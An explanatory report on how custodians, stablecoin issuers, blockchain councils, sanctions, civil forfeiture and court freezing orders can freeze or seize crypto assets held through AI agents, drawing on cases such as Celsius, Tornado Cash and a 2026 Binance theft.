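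ConductAtlas' *Coinbase User Agreement*, a tracker's record of the terms on 1 October 2026, quotes a clause that lets Coinbase suspend an ordinary account, or only its outgoing transfers of digital assets, at its sole discretion. US customers who reach Coinbase through another company's app depend on both firms. The other company is solely responsible for the app and customer service, and Coinbase can amend its terms at any time by posting a new version.

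Circle's *Agent Wallets* describes a system in which signing a transfer takes two key shares, one held by the user and one by Circle. The agent sees neither. Circle cannot move the money without the user's authorisation, which protects the user from expropriation by Circle. But the user also needs Circle's share to sign, and Circle screens every transfer against sanctions controls before sending it to the blockchain, so it can stop a payment while leaving the balance in the wallet. As the issuer of USDC, Circle can also separately blacklist the address.

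Cobo, a custody firm, offers a wallet that the user pairs with an AI agent through a phone app. The user approves or rejects the agent's proposed actions and can revoke its access. The agent is probably more likely to lose control of the assets this way than through Cobo closing the account.

Some products shift part of the loss away from the customer. MetaMask's *Architecture* describes an agent wallet with a guarantee of up to $10,000 on transactions deemed safe, subject to eligibility and other terms. US federal rules limit a consumer's liability for unauthorised electronic transfers from a bank account, but generally not for transfers by someone the consumer gave the login to. A bank could argue that this exclusion covers a payment by the customer's own AI agent.

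### When the custodian fails

A custodian can also go bankrupt, and the contract then helps determine who owns the assets. Celsius Network, a US cryptocurrency lender, paid interest on coins that customers placed in its Earn accounts. It stopped withdrawals in June 2022 and filed for bankruptcy a month later. On 4 January 2023 Judge Martin Glenn, of the federal bankruptcy court in New York, ruled that the coins in the Earn accounts belonged to Celsius. There were about 600,000 of these accounts, and their coins were worth about $4.2 billion when the company failed.

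Customers had clicked to accept terms that transferred title to Celsius and let it lend or sell the coins. The ruling left them with unsecured claims, so they shared what remained with other creditors, although Judge Glenn allowed individuals to pursue arguments such as fraud. Customers with Celsius custody accounts, whose terms left title with the customer, generally recovered a larger share.

An AI agent could move its principal from the safer position to the weaker one. Suppose a baker tells an agent to earn a better return on $5,000 in coins, and the agent accepts new terms and moves the coins from a custody account to one that pays interest. Under the rules on electronic agents, that acceptance would probably bind the baker, who may never have read the terms and would see the same balance on the screen as before.

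Coinbase's user agreement, as quoted by ConductAtlas, says that title to digital assets stays with the customer at all times, which is the opposite of Celsius's clause. That should help keep the coins from Coinbase's creditors in a bankruptcy, but it cannot replace coins that have gone missing.

Bank deposits have stronger protection. The FDIC insures up to $250,000 per depositor at each US bank, and the UK scheme covers up to £120,000 but excludes accounts at payment firms. Customers who withdraw money before a firm fails may still lose it, because a US bankruptcy estate can sometimes recover payments the firm made in the 90 days before it filed.

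### Recognising the exposure

An assessor should first ask whether any firm has to act before the asset can move. If one does, the asset is exposed to suspension, even if the seller describes the wallet as self-custody. The contract should then answer four questions:

- Who is the customer, and can the firm reach that person?
- When may the firm suspend transfers or end the service?
- Who pays if the agent makes a mistake or an attacker misuses it?
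- Who has title to the assets while the firm holds them?

If a firm pays interest on deposited coins, the assessor should look closely at the last question, because the firm usually earns that interest by lending the coins out. The assessor should also estimate how long the principal could manage without the money. A bakery whose $5,000 is stuck for a month may miss some flour deliveries. An agent trading with borrowed money could lose its whole position in an afternoon if a block stops it from adding collateral, even if the firm later returns all the money in the account.

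## Freezes by stablecoin issuers and blockchain networks

The company that issues a stablecoin can stop any address from sending it, even when an AI agent holds the tokens under its own private key and has no bank or exchange that can close its account. This exposure is common because the new payment protocols for agents run mostly on USDC and USDT. On some blockchain networks, a small group can also freeze or move coins that have no issuer.

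### How a freeze works in the token's code

A stablecoin is a table of balances inside a smart contract. Suppose a bakery's AI agent holds 5,000 USDC and pays a flour mill 100. The agent signs a request with its private key, and the contract subtracts 100 from the bakery's balance and adds 100 to the mill's. The issuer reserves the power to add addresses to a blocklist, which the contract checks at every transfer. If the sender is on the list, the transfer fails and the tokens stay at the sender's address.

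Self-custody does not protect against an issuer's freeze. The private key only authorises requests, and the issuer's contract rejects requests from a blocked address even if the signature is valid. To block an address, the issuer does not need a copy of the key, access to the host's machine or the holder's name. The block covers the address's whole balance of that token, including what the holder earned honestly. Other assets at the address, such as ether, are unaffected because the issuer's contract does not record them.

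The two main stablecoins, USDC and USDT, handle blocked addresses differently. Circle's USDC contract checks both sender and recipient, so a blocked address can neither send nor receive the token. Tether's Ethereum contract checks only the sender, so customers who don't know about the block can keep paying USDT into an address that cannot spend it. An AI agent that sells its services could keep losing income this way until somebody noticed.

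Tether can also destroy the tokens at a blocked address and issue the same number to another address. In *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) traced $24.8 million of USDT that Tether destroyed to recover funds, for example after a user sent tokens to an address for which nobody has a key. Tether can return stolen tokens to a victim in the same way. If it reissued a lawful holder's tokens to someone else, the freeze would become an expropriation. Circle's published code for USDC has no equivalent function, but Circle can replace the contract's code.

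### The duty to be able to freeze

United States law will soon require companies that issue stablecoins for payments to be able to freeze them. Under the GENIUS Act, signed into law on 18 July 2025, a company may issue these stablecoins only if it has the technical ability to obey any "lawful order" and will obey it. The Act defines a lawful order as a final order from a court or federal agency, under federal law, that requires the issuer to seize, freeze or burn its tokens or prevent their transfer. The order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity and be open to review or appeal.

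That last condition helps holders because it gives them a decision to contest. But the Act does not prohibit an issuer from freezing tokens under its own terms of service without an order.

The GENIUS Act takes effect on 18 January 2027. The OCC published its final rule for issuers in October 2026. According to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026), the rule covers matters such as reserves, redemption and custody, and leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking with the Treasury.

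The rules on freezing belong to that second group and are less advanced. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) reports that the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and its sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), jointly proposed them on 8 April 2026. Under the proposal, an issuer would need the technical means to block, freeze and reject transfers. Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) explains that this requirement extends to secondary-market transfers, in which the issuer is involved only through its smart contract. The bakery's payment to the mill is a transfer of this kind.

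Under Treasury's proposal, stablecoin issuers' duty to monitor for illicit transfers would be narrower than their duty to be able to stop them. Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* notes that FinCEN did not propose a standalone programme for monitoring the secondary market. In many cases, an issuer could therefore wait for an order or a complaint before acting, although its sanctions duties may still require some screening.

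Comments on the proposal closed on 9 June 2026, and Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the two offices want the rules to take effect 12 months after they issue a final version. They had not issued it when the OCC acted in October, so on that timetable the detailed rules would not apply before late 2027. The Act's own duty to obey lawful orders does not depend on the rules taking effect.

In June 2026, FinCEN and the banking agencies proposed that stablecoin issuers should check the identity only of customers who deal with them directly. Sanneh (2026), in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*, reports that the agencies considered it unfeasible to check every holder. Under this proposal, an AI in case C could receive and spend USDC without an identity check by Circle, but Circle would have nobody to question before blocking the AI's address.

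The other proposal, from August, would extend liability under the Act to exchanges. *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that it also raises compliance questions for stablecoins issued abroad. These questions matter most for USDT, because its issuer, Tether, is based in El Salvador. The Act lets US exchanges offer a foreign company's stablecoin only if that company can and does obey lawful orders. Tether already blocks far more addresses than Circle, so this requirement is unlikely to change much for USDT holders.

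### How often issuers freeze tokens

Wu and colleagues collected every blocked address they could find for USDT and USDC on Ethereum between November 2017 and August 2025. They then removed addresses that the issuer later unblocked, addresses involved in recovering misdirected tokens, shared services such as exchange deposit clusters, and addresses that had never received the token. The percentages in the lower part of the table are based on the remaining addresses.

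| | USDT | USDC |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked addresses found | 2,418 | 341 |
| Remaining after exclusions | 1,990 | 123 |
| Value frozen | $1.41 billion | $108 million |
| Average per remaining address | $709,000 | $880,000 |
| On the US sanctions list | 26 (1.3%) | 15 (12.2%) |
| In a public US court case | 121 (6.1%) | 18 (14.6%) |
| Behaved like a phishing scheme | 431 (21.7%) | 30 (24.4%) |
| No reason found | 1,412 (71.0%) | 60 (48.8%) |
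| Empty when the freeze took effect | 146 (7.3%) | 23 (18.7%) |

Across both tokens, the researchers could tie only 180 of 2,113 frozen addresses (8.5%) to a sanctions listing or a court case. They conclude that issuers impose most freezes without a public sanctions decision. The other freezes are not necessarily arbitrary, since some probably rest on sealed warrants or on requests from police outside the United States, which the researchers could not see. But a holder who looks for a public reason will usually not find one, and so will not know whom to persuade to lift the freeze.

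The first round of filtering removed 102 USDC addresses, 30% of the total. These should all be addresses that Circle later unblocked, because the category of misdirected tokens applied only to USDT. Wu and colleagues write that such reversals typically involve tests, false positives or resolved compliance problems. They do not separate these groups, so the share of wrongly blocked holders who got their tokens back is unknown.

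Other counts, including that of Griffin and colleagues (2025), are much larger. Differences in scope can produce a large gap. Wu and colleagues cover only Ethereum, although a large part of all USDT circulates on another blockchain, Tron, and they exclude freezes that the issuer later lifted. They also value each address at its balance just before the freeze, which leaves out money that had already passed through it and tokens that arrived afterwards. A count that covers every blockchain is better for estimating how much money issuers have ever blocked, while the narrower count is better for comparing the two issuers and their reasons for freezing.

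The 2,759 blocked addresses come to about 355 a year, on a blockchain where several million addresses hold one of the two tokens. As a rough estimate, an ordinary holder's hazard rate is therefore far below 0.001 a year. The average sums suggest that issuers mostly act against large balances, so a bakery with $5,000 is an unlikely target. An AI that takes payments from strangers faces a higher risk, because some of them may pay with stolen tokens. An AI in case C might also send many small transfers to new addresses, which could look like fraud to an analyst who has nobody to ask about them.

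Freezes can also come too late. A freeze is a blockchain transaction, so it takes effect only once the network has processed it. Tether's freezes also need approval from several signatories, which adds a delay. The researchers found nine USDT addresses that moved out substantial sums (a median of $3.8 million) in the last four minutes before a freeze. Far more money left days or weeks earlier, when no freeze was in progress.

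### The Binance theft

The largest test of these powers came on 29 October 2026, when thieves emptied wallets belonging to Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack*, a report by the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, puts the loss at about $6.36 billion across ten blockchains. It attributes the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, and finds signs that the thieves had compromised the systems that signed Binance's transfers. North Korea denied involvement.

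Some of the stolen funds were in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer, and some were in stablecoins. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) describes the next hour as a race to exchange the stablecoins for assets without an issuer. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) sets out TRM's timeline of the response. The times below are measured from the main sweep of Binance's wallets.

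| Who acted | First action | Time after the main sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | Froze 971 million USDT | 37 minutes |
| Circle | Froze 823 million USDC | 40 minutes |
| Ripple | Froze 40.5 million RLUSD, its stablecoin | 1 hour 37 minutes |
| World Liberty Financial | Froze 27.8 million USD1, its stablecoin | 1 hour 46 minutes |
| Arbitrum's Security Council | Moved ether and ARB tokens worth about $30 million | 3 hours 44 minutes |

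Tether and Circle froze $1.8 billion within about 40 minutes, or nearer 50 if Chainalysis is right that the first freezes came 13 minutes later than TRM says. Tether eventually froze about $1.77 billion in total, and by 00:30 UTC freezes from all sources totaled about $2.7 billion, or 42% of the stolen money. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) reports that Elliptic, a third analytics firm, later counted 44% of a slightly larger loss as frozen.

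Before the freezes began, the thieves spent nearly 20 minutes swapping $325 million of stablecoins for ether worth about $285 million, giving up 12% of the value to hold an asset that no issuer could block. *Binance's $6.4 billion hack* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026) points out that the discount also reflected the size and urgency of the trade, so a patient seller would lose much less. The freezes caught a further $175 million that the thieves had moved to intermediate wallets.

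Most of what the thieves kept had no issuer that could freeze it. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts these assets at $2.4 billion, which Novaknown lists as more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin. The remaining $1.26 billion or so was in other tokens, including 233 million XRP worth about $296 million. Ripple, the company most closely associated with XRP, could freeze its own stablecoin but not XRP.

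In February 2025, the same group stole $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, almost all of it in ether. Several weeks later, companies had frozen only about $43 million, or roughly 3%. Novaknown attributes the difference between the Bybit and Binance outcomes to the kind of asset rather than to a better response. The Binance theft alone supports this, because the same firms, responding to the same thieves on the same night, stopped most of a very large sum in stablecoins but almost none of the ether, apart from the coins on Arbitrum.

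A freeze also does not by itself return money to its owner. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reported on 22 November that Elliptic counted $2.85 billion as frozen, while Binance would not confirm how much it had received back. Binance can at least ask for the money in its own name and prove that it owned the wallets.

The response affected people who had stolen nothing. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, warns that some of the wallets issuers blocked did not belong to the hackers, and that a self-custody wallet that receives tainted tokens could be blocked next. World Liberty Financial, for example, froze USD1 in Binance's own compromised wallet. Binance halted withdrawals, and Novaknown reports that traders using borrowed money lost positions because they could not add collateral while deposits were frozen. An AI agent trading on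 the exchange for a customer would have faced the same restrictions.

Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) reports that Elliptic found no evidence that AI agents made decisions in the theft. The case is still a good guide to what would happen to a large AI-controlled holding that came under suspicion, because the issuers' blocking functions work on addresses, whether the holder is a human or an AI. Tether and Circle acted within an hour, but this was the largest theft in the history of cryptocurrency, and few other holdings would get their attention so fast.

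### Networks that can move coins without the key

Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, but whoever can change a blockchain's software may be able to freeze or take the coins on it. The number of people who must agree to a change varies greatly between networks.

Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions cheaply and records the results on Ethereum. Its Security Council has 12 members, elected by holders of the ARB token, and any nine of them can change the network's code in an emergency. After the Binance theft, the council used this power to take coins from an address whose key it did not have.

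Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) describes how Arbitrum's council moved the stolen coins. Arbitrum accepts some instructions through a contract on Ethereum called the Inbox. Normally, an instruction to move coins out of an address works only if the holder of the address's key has authorised it with a signature. The council temporarily upgraded the Inbox so that it could submit transfers from the thieves' address without one. The computers that run Arbitrum processed these transfers as valid and moved 8,425 ether and 74.6 million ARB out of the address.

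An issuer's freeze normally leaves the balance in place, whereas the council moved the coins to an address the thieves did not control. This was not a seizure in the sense used here, because the council is not a state. It was not an expropriation either, because the thieves had no right to the coins, but the same steps against a lawful holder would be an expropriation.

The intervention revived an argument about whether such networks are decentralised. Brooks (2026), in *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, presents it as a test of the network's emergency powers and of who controls upgrades. There is reason to trust how the council used its power this time, because it had an elected mandate and acted in public against an obvious theft. But these facts do not limit the power, and a court could order the council's publicly known members to use it again. An assessor should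 therefore treat ether on Arbitrum as an asset that a small group can take.

In May 2025 thieves stole more than $200 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The operators of the computers that run Sui blocked about $162 million of it, then approved a change that moved the coins without the thieves' signature. In 2016 most of Ethereum's users adopted new software that reversed a theft from an investment fund called The DAO. A minority continued with the original ledger, now known as Ethereum Classic.

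The Ethereum case shows that even a large network can rewrite its ledger, but thousands of people had to agree to the change, and it split the network permanently. Ethereum was a year old at the time and has not reversed a theft since. Bitcoin's users have never reversed one. For coins held directly on either network, such an intervention is very unlikely unless the holding is large enough to threaten the whole network.

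### What a holder can do about a freeze

The holder of a frozen balance first has to find out who wanted the freeze, because the ledger records the freeze but not the reason for it. If the police or a government agency asked for it, the holder will probably have to persuade them to agree before the issuer lifts it. If the issuer acted on its own suspicion, the holder can send it evidence of where the tokens came from. The issuer loses little money from a delay, because it keeps the reserves that back the frozen tokens and the interest those reserves earn.

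A holder could appeal a lawful order under the GENIUS Act, but when an issuer freezes tokens voluntarily, the holder is left with a claim against the issuer. Tether faced suits in 2026 over $42.4 million and $2.76 million, sums large enough to justify hiring lawyers in more than one country. A small business with $5,000 frozen would spend more than that on its lawyers' first letters.

A claimant of any size faces several obstacles. Someone who bought tokens on the open market may never have signed a contract with the issuer. The issuer's published terms may still apply, and they tend to favour the issuer. Circle, for instance, reserves a right to block addresses. Without a contract, the holder could allege conversion, the wrong of interfering with another person's property. New York's courts have extended conversion to some electronic records, but in English law it covers only things one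 can physically possess. Liu's proposed remedy for the impairment of digital assets would fill part of this gap. If the issuer is based abroad, the holder must also show that the court has jurisdiction over the issuer.

US law protects companies from liability for what they do in good faith to comply with sanctions. This would be a strong defence for a freeze that follows a sanctions listing, such as Circle's 2022 blocking of addresses linked to Tornado Cash, a coin-mixing service. It would be much weaker for a freeze without a sanctions order. According to Wu and colleagues, only about 2% of blocked addresses were on the US sanctions list, so issuers will often need a different defence.

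In case A, the principal can use all these routes and offer the agent's transaction records as evidence. The baker should expect questions about the agent's customers, since a payment from one of them may have caused the block.

A hidden principal in case B would first have to come forward, and the authority that requested the freeze may be looking for that person. If two parties each claim to be the principal, the issuer can keep the assets frozen until a court decides between them.

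An AI in case C could write to the issuer and explain where its tokens came from. The issuer might believe it and unblock the address, since a company is free to correct its own mistake. But the AI could not compel an answer, and a lawyer willing to help would have no client to file a claim for. Anyone with legal standing and a plausible claim, such as a theft victim, could ask Tether to destroy the blocked USDT and reissue it to them. Unless another person claimed the money, nobody would be entitled to oppose the request.

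## Sanctions, forfeiture and court freezing orders

Even if no issuer can freeze an asset, a state has power over the people who own, host or trade it. The government can put someone with an interest in the asset on a sanctions list, or go to court to take title by forfeiture. A court can also freeze the asset at the request of a private claimant, such as a theft victim.

| Route | Who decides | Who must obey | Who may object |
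|---|---|---|---|
| US sanctions | The Treasury, without a judge | US citizens, residents and companies, and anyone in the United States | The listed person, and others whom the listing harms |
| US civil forfeiture | A judge, or the seizing agency if nobody files a claim | Whoever holds the asset | Any person who can prove an interest in it |
| Court freezing order | A judge, often after hearing only the claimant | The defendant, and others within the court's reach who know of the order | The defendant, and others whom the order affects |

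### How US sanctions work

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, usually does this by adding a name to a public list. Anyone in the United States who holds the listed person's property must then block it and, within ten business days, report it to OFAC. They may not deal with that person without a licence.

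Sanctions count as a freeze here because the listed person keeps title. They can last for decades, and the United States still blocks Cuban assets it froze in 1963. A listed person can petition OFAC for removal or sue, but judges tend to defer to the executive on national security. Other people whose property is blocked because of a listing can apply for a licence to release it.

OFAC can impose civil penalties on people who did not know they were breaking the rules. If the bakery's AI agent orders flour from a supplier on the list, the baker could owe a penalty. OFAC considers precautions when it sets the amount, so the penalty could be lower if the baker had set the agent to check the list before paying.

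### Tornado Cash

Anyone can follow ether from one address to the next on Ethereum's public ledger. Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts launched in 2019, prevents this. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ether, into a pool and keeps a secret code. Later the user submits a cryptographic proof that they know the code for one of the deposits, without revealing which one, and the contract pays 1 ether to a new address. Observers can see every deposit and withdrawal but cannot match them.

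In May 2020, Tornado Cash's developers, Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev, gave up their power to change its main pools. After that, nobody could alter the contracts or switch them off.

OFAC added Tornado Cash and the addresses of its contracts to the sanctions list on 8 August 2022. The Treasury said the service had been used to launder more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation. The $7 billion figure was close to the total that had ever passed through the service. The analytics firm Elliptic traced about $1.5 billion to crime.

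Private firms did most of the enforcement. Circle blocked the listed addresses, which held about 75,000 USDC. GitHub, a code-sharing site, took down the project's code and suspended the developers' accounts. Infura and Alchemy, which connect many wallets to Ethereum, stopped passing on requests to the contracts. Tether did not block the listed addresses and said it was waiting for an instruction from law enforcement.

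Several trading websites went further than the sanctions list required and blocked visitors whose addresses had merely received ether from Tornado Cash. Somebody then sent small amounts from the service to the public addresses of celebrities, who had no way to refuse them. OFAC said that its rules technically applied to these people but that it would not prioritize enforcement against them. Someone could do the same to an AI agent with a public address, and a website's automatic filter may block the agent before anyone asks where the ether came from.

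The contracts themselves kept working throughout.

### The ruling in Van Loon

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury, with funding from Coinbase. A federal judge in Texas ruled against them in August 2023. The Fifth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision on 26 November 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*.

Judge Don Willett's opinion depends on the meaning of "property". IEEPA lets the president block property, which in ordinary usage means something a person can own. Willett reasoned that nobody can own the unchangeable contracts because nobody controls them or can exclude anyone else from using them. He pointed out that North Korean hackers could still use the contracts after the sanctions.

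The Treasury argued that its regulations define property to include contracts and services. Willett replied that a smart contract of this kind is not a contract in the legal sense, because there is no other party to agree with. He also thought it was a tool used to provide a service rather than a service itself. He accepted that criminals use the software, but left it to Congress to update a law written before the internet.

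The decision binds federal trial courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and other judges may disagree. Two trial judges, one in Texas and one in Florida, had accepted the Treasury's view that the organisation behind Tornado Cash had an interest in the contracts. The decision also does not cover contracts that somebody can still change.

The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list on 21 March 2025, more than 31 months after adding it, and argued that the case was now moot. The Texas judge disagreed, and in April he declared the listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

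### The prosecution of Roman Storm

The ruling did not protect the developers. A Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to 64 months in prison, and he appealed. The Treasury had put Semenov on its sanctions list in 2023 and left him there when it removed Tornado Cash.

US prosecutors charged Storm in August 2023 with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. His lawyers argued that he had no control over what strangers did with the software. Prosecutors focused on the parts of the business he and his partners still ran, such as the website, and on the money they made from it.

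On 6 August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm on the unlicensed business charge, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on the other two charges. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors sought a second trial on the undecided charges. The judge had not sentenced him by then.

Later in August 2025 a senior Justice Department official said that merely writing code, without ill intent, is not a crime. That offers some reassurance to a programmer who publishes an AI agent and has no further involvement with it, but less to one who keeps running the agent's website and collecting its fees.

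### Software, coins and people

Sanctions law treats an AI, its coins and the people who deal with it separately. Under *Van Loon*, the Treasury might be unable to block an AI that nobody can own, because the AI would not be property. That would not by itself put the AI's coins, or the people who deal with it, beyond the reach of sanctions.

An AI model is a set of files on somebody's computer, and the host can change them, delete them or refuse access to them. Willett found that this kind of control was missing in Tornado Cash. A model that its developer has released for anyone to download is closer to Tornado Cash, because the developer cannot recall the copies. But each running copy still has a host, and the developer may still claim copyright in the model. The ruling would fit an unchangeable smart contract that an AI uses to store its money much better than it fits the AI itself.

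The coins are different because people can own them. Coins that passed through Tornado Cash belonged to the people who deposited them, and *Van Loon* does not stop the Treasury from blocking coins in which a sanctioned person has an interest. It makes no difference whether a human or an AI signs the transfers. In case A, what matters is whether the principal is on the list. In case B, OFAC does not need to know the principal's legal name, since it can list a group under an alias, as it did with the Lazarus Group.

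Case C is harder for the Treasury because IEEPA requires a foreign interest in the property, and OFAC's definitions of a person cover individuals and organisations but not software. If nobody has an interest in the coins, IEEPA may not reach them. It would be a mistake to rely on this, because OFAC reads "interest" very broadly, and a foreign developer or a foreign customer owed a refund might have one. OFAC could also list the address and defend the decision later. The AI could not sue to have the address removed, although its customers might be able to, as Tornado Cash users did.

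A US company that rents a server or sells anything to a sanctioned person's AI breaks the law, even if the AI's software is not property. *Van Loon* does not require private firms to accept anyone's coins, so an exchange can still refuse a deposit that came through Tornado Cash if it considers the risk too high.

### Civil forfeiture

In a civil forfeiture, the government sues the asset itself, which explains case names such as *United States v. Approximately 69,370 Bitcoin*. The government does not need to convict anyone or even identify the owner, so the procedure is well suited to AI-controlled wallets.

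The government needs a legal ground for forfeiture, most often that the asset is the proceeds of a crime or was involved in money laundering. An AI's lawful earnings do not become forfeitable just because the AI has no owner.

A government also needs practical control of the assets, which for coins in self-custody means having the private key or the cooperation of someone who has it. Investigators may find a key when they search a computer. In October 2025, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn filed a forfeiture case against 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, that they linked to a Cambodian fraud network. The coins had been in self-custody wallets, but the government already had them when it filed and did not explain how it had got them.

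Section 983 of Title 18 of the US Code and Supplemental Rule G of the federal civil rules set out the procedure after a seizure. For most property worth up to $500,000, the seizing agency can initially handle the case without going to court. It must normally send written notice to interested parties within 60 days of the seizure. If someone files a claim, the government has 90 days to go to court, obtain a criminal indictment that covers the asset, or return it.

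In court, the government must publish a notice, usually on an official website for at least 30 consecutive days. It must also write to anyone who reasonably appears to be a potential claimant. Someone who gets a letter has at least 35 days to respond, and everyone else has 60 days from when the notice first appears on the website.

A claimant must identify the asset, state their interest in it and sign the claim under penalty of perjury. They must then file an answer to the government's complaint within 21 days. The government can send written questions about the claimant's identity and connection to the asset, and can ask the judge to strike out the claim if the claimant fails to prove an interest.

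Well-funded human claimants lose at this stage too. A hacker whom the government called Individual X took the 69,370 bitcoin from Silk Road, an illegal online market. Battle Born Investments said it had acquired rights to the coins through the bankruptcy of a man it believed to be Individual X or connected to him. The courts found the link too weak. The Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal in October 2024, and the government kept the coins.

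If a claimant proves an interest, the government has to show that the asset is more likely than not forfeitable. Even then, the claimant can win as an innocent owner. To qualify, someone who acquired the asset after the crime must have paid for it in good faith, without reasonable cause to suspect it was forfeitable.

Suppose a customer pays the bakery $5,000 in stolen coins for a wedding order, the agent accepts them, and the police seize them. The baker can file a claim without posting a bond, show the invoice and argue that nothing about the order looked suspicious. If the claim succeeds in court, the government generally pays the baker's reasonable legal fees, so a small claim is more realistic than suing a stablecoin issuer. The agent's records could help or hurt the claim. If the agent had flagged the payment as suspicious in a log the baker never read, a court would have to decide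 whether that flag gave the baker cause for suspicion.

A hidden principal in case B has to sign a sworn statement of identity to make a claim. Prosecutors can use that statement, and a judge can reject the claim of someone who is staying out of the US to avoid criminal charges there.

An AI in case C could not file a claim itself, even if it found the notice on the website, gathered its transaction records and drafted a good answer well within the deadline. Section 983 gives the right to claim to a "person", and a signature under penalty of perjury presupposes a signer whom the state can prosecute. A sympathetic human could sign instead, but would have to prove their own interest in the property. The innocent owner defence also excludes a nominee who has no real control over the property.

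If nobody else files a claim, the government asks for a default judgment. The judge checks that the government gave proper notice and that its complaint describes a valid ground for forfeiture, but normally accepts the facts in the complaint as true. The government may therefore win with weak evidence that a lawyer could have discredited. The outcome is different if a developer or a theft victim files a claim, but they would want the coins for themselves.

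### Criminal forfeiture and state law

Criminal forfeiture is part of a convicted person's sentence, so it requires a human or corporate defendant. In 2024 a judge in Washington, D.C., sentenced Roman Sterlingov, who ran the older mixing service Bitcoin Fog, to twelve and a half years in prison and ordered him to forfeit his interest in the service's wallet, which contained about 1,345 bitcoin. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the appeals court upheld the conviction and found the forensic evidence linking Sterlingov to the service reliable enough. Others who claim the forfeited property can petition the court afterwards, but a petitioner also has to be a person.

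A defendant gains little by putting coins out of reach, because the court can order the forfeiture of other property of equal value. In case A, a principal who cannot or will not recover coins from an AI could lose a house instead. In case C, the AI owns no house and nobody can prosecute it, so the government would have to bring a civil case against the coins.

Some state forfeiture laws require the government to show more than federal law does. Since 2017, Connecticut has generally required a criminal conviction or a plea before the state can keep property through civil forfeiture. This protects owners who have not been convicted, but it would also obstruct a state prosecutor who found criminal proceeds in a wallet controlled by an AI in case C, because there might be nobody to convict. The prosecutor could refer the matter to a federal agency, which does not need a conviction for civil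 forfeiture.

Legislators have also begun to name digital assets in these laws. An Arizona bill would have extended the state's forfeiture rules to digital assets and paid part of the proceeds into a state reserve fund. Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed it in July 2025 because she thought it would discourage local police from working with the state on such cases.

### Orders against persons unknown

A theft victim can seek a court order without waiting for a prosecutor. Courts in England, and in places that follow English law, will make orders against "persons unknown", using that description in place of a defendant's name. The court made such an order in *AA v Persons Unknown*, the ransom case that established bitcoin as property.

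Claimants usually ask for a freezing order and a proprietary injunction together. The freezing order forbids the defendant to dispose of assets up to a stated value, whichever assets they are, so that something is left to pay a judgment. The proprietary injunction protects particular assets that the claimant claims to own, and it can bind innocent people who now hold them.

Fieldfisher's *Order order Binance case enhances English courts* describes an earlier case of this type, in which the claimants lost more than $2.6 million. They sought both kinds of order against unidentified fraudsters, along with orders to disclose information. The court treated the cryptocurrency as located in England because one claimant was based there. By that reasoning, a victim in London could bring an English case over coins controlled by an AI on a server anywhere in the world.

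The judge often hears only the claimant at first, since a warning would give the defendant time to move the assets. In exchange, the claimant must disclose facts that favour the other side and promise to pay for any loss the order wrongly causes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm that has acted for Binance, reports a Hong Kong case in which an individual obtained an injunction over one of Binance's wallets. The court cancelled it because he had held back relevant facts without a good explanation and had not shown that he could pay compensation. An AI in case C would have no standing to raise such faults.

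### The Abu Dhabi order

In November 2026, after the theft of 29 October, Binance went to the courts of Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) as the claimant. ADGM is a financial zone that applies English common law and is Binance's global hub. Its courts had established only in 2025 that they could freeze assets worldwide to support the enforcement of a claim. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ADGM Courts decide they have jurisdiction to issue worldwide freezing orders* covers that ruling, which concerned named companies and an arbitration award of $149 million.

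Binance announced on 18 November that Justice William Stone had granted a worldwide freezing order for up to $6.5 billion. That figure is a ceiling, not a sum Binance has recovered (Halvorsen, 2026, *Binance wins $6.5B worldwide freeze served on the blockchain*). The defendants are the unidentified thieves, who cannot be handed the papers, so Binance's lawyers give notice to about 26,000 blockchain addresses they have linked to the stolen assets.

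The lawyers add addresses as the coins move, because a fixed list would soon be out of date, and publish each addition so that exchanges and issuers can act on it. An address can therefore come under the order long after the judge signed it. If a thief paid the bakery's agent for bread, the agent's address could end up on the register, and the baker would have to persuade Binance or a court in Abu Dhabi to remove it.

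Justice Stone also granted proprietary injunctions and orders to hand over stolen assets. CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Circle, World Liberty Financial and 16 other companies must keep the stolen tokens frozen. The companies may not lend or swap the tokens, or mix them with other assets. The court said it was not accusing these companies of wrongdoing. Tether, which is not among them, said it would work directly with Binance on reissuing the tokens.

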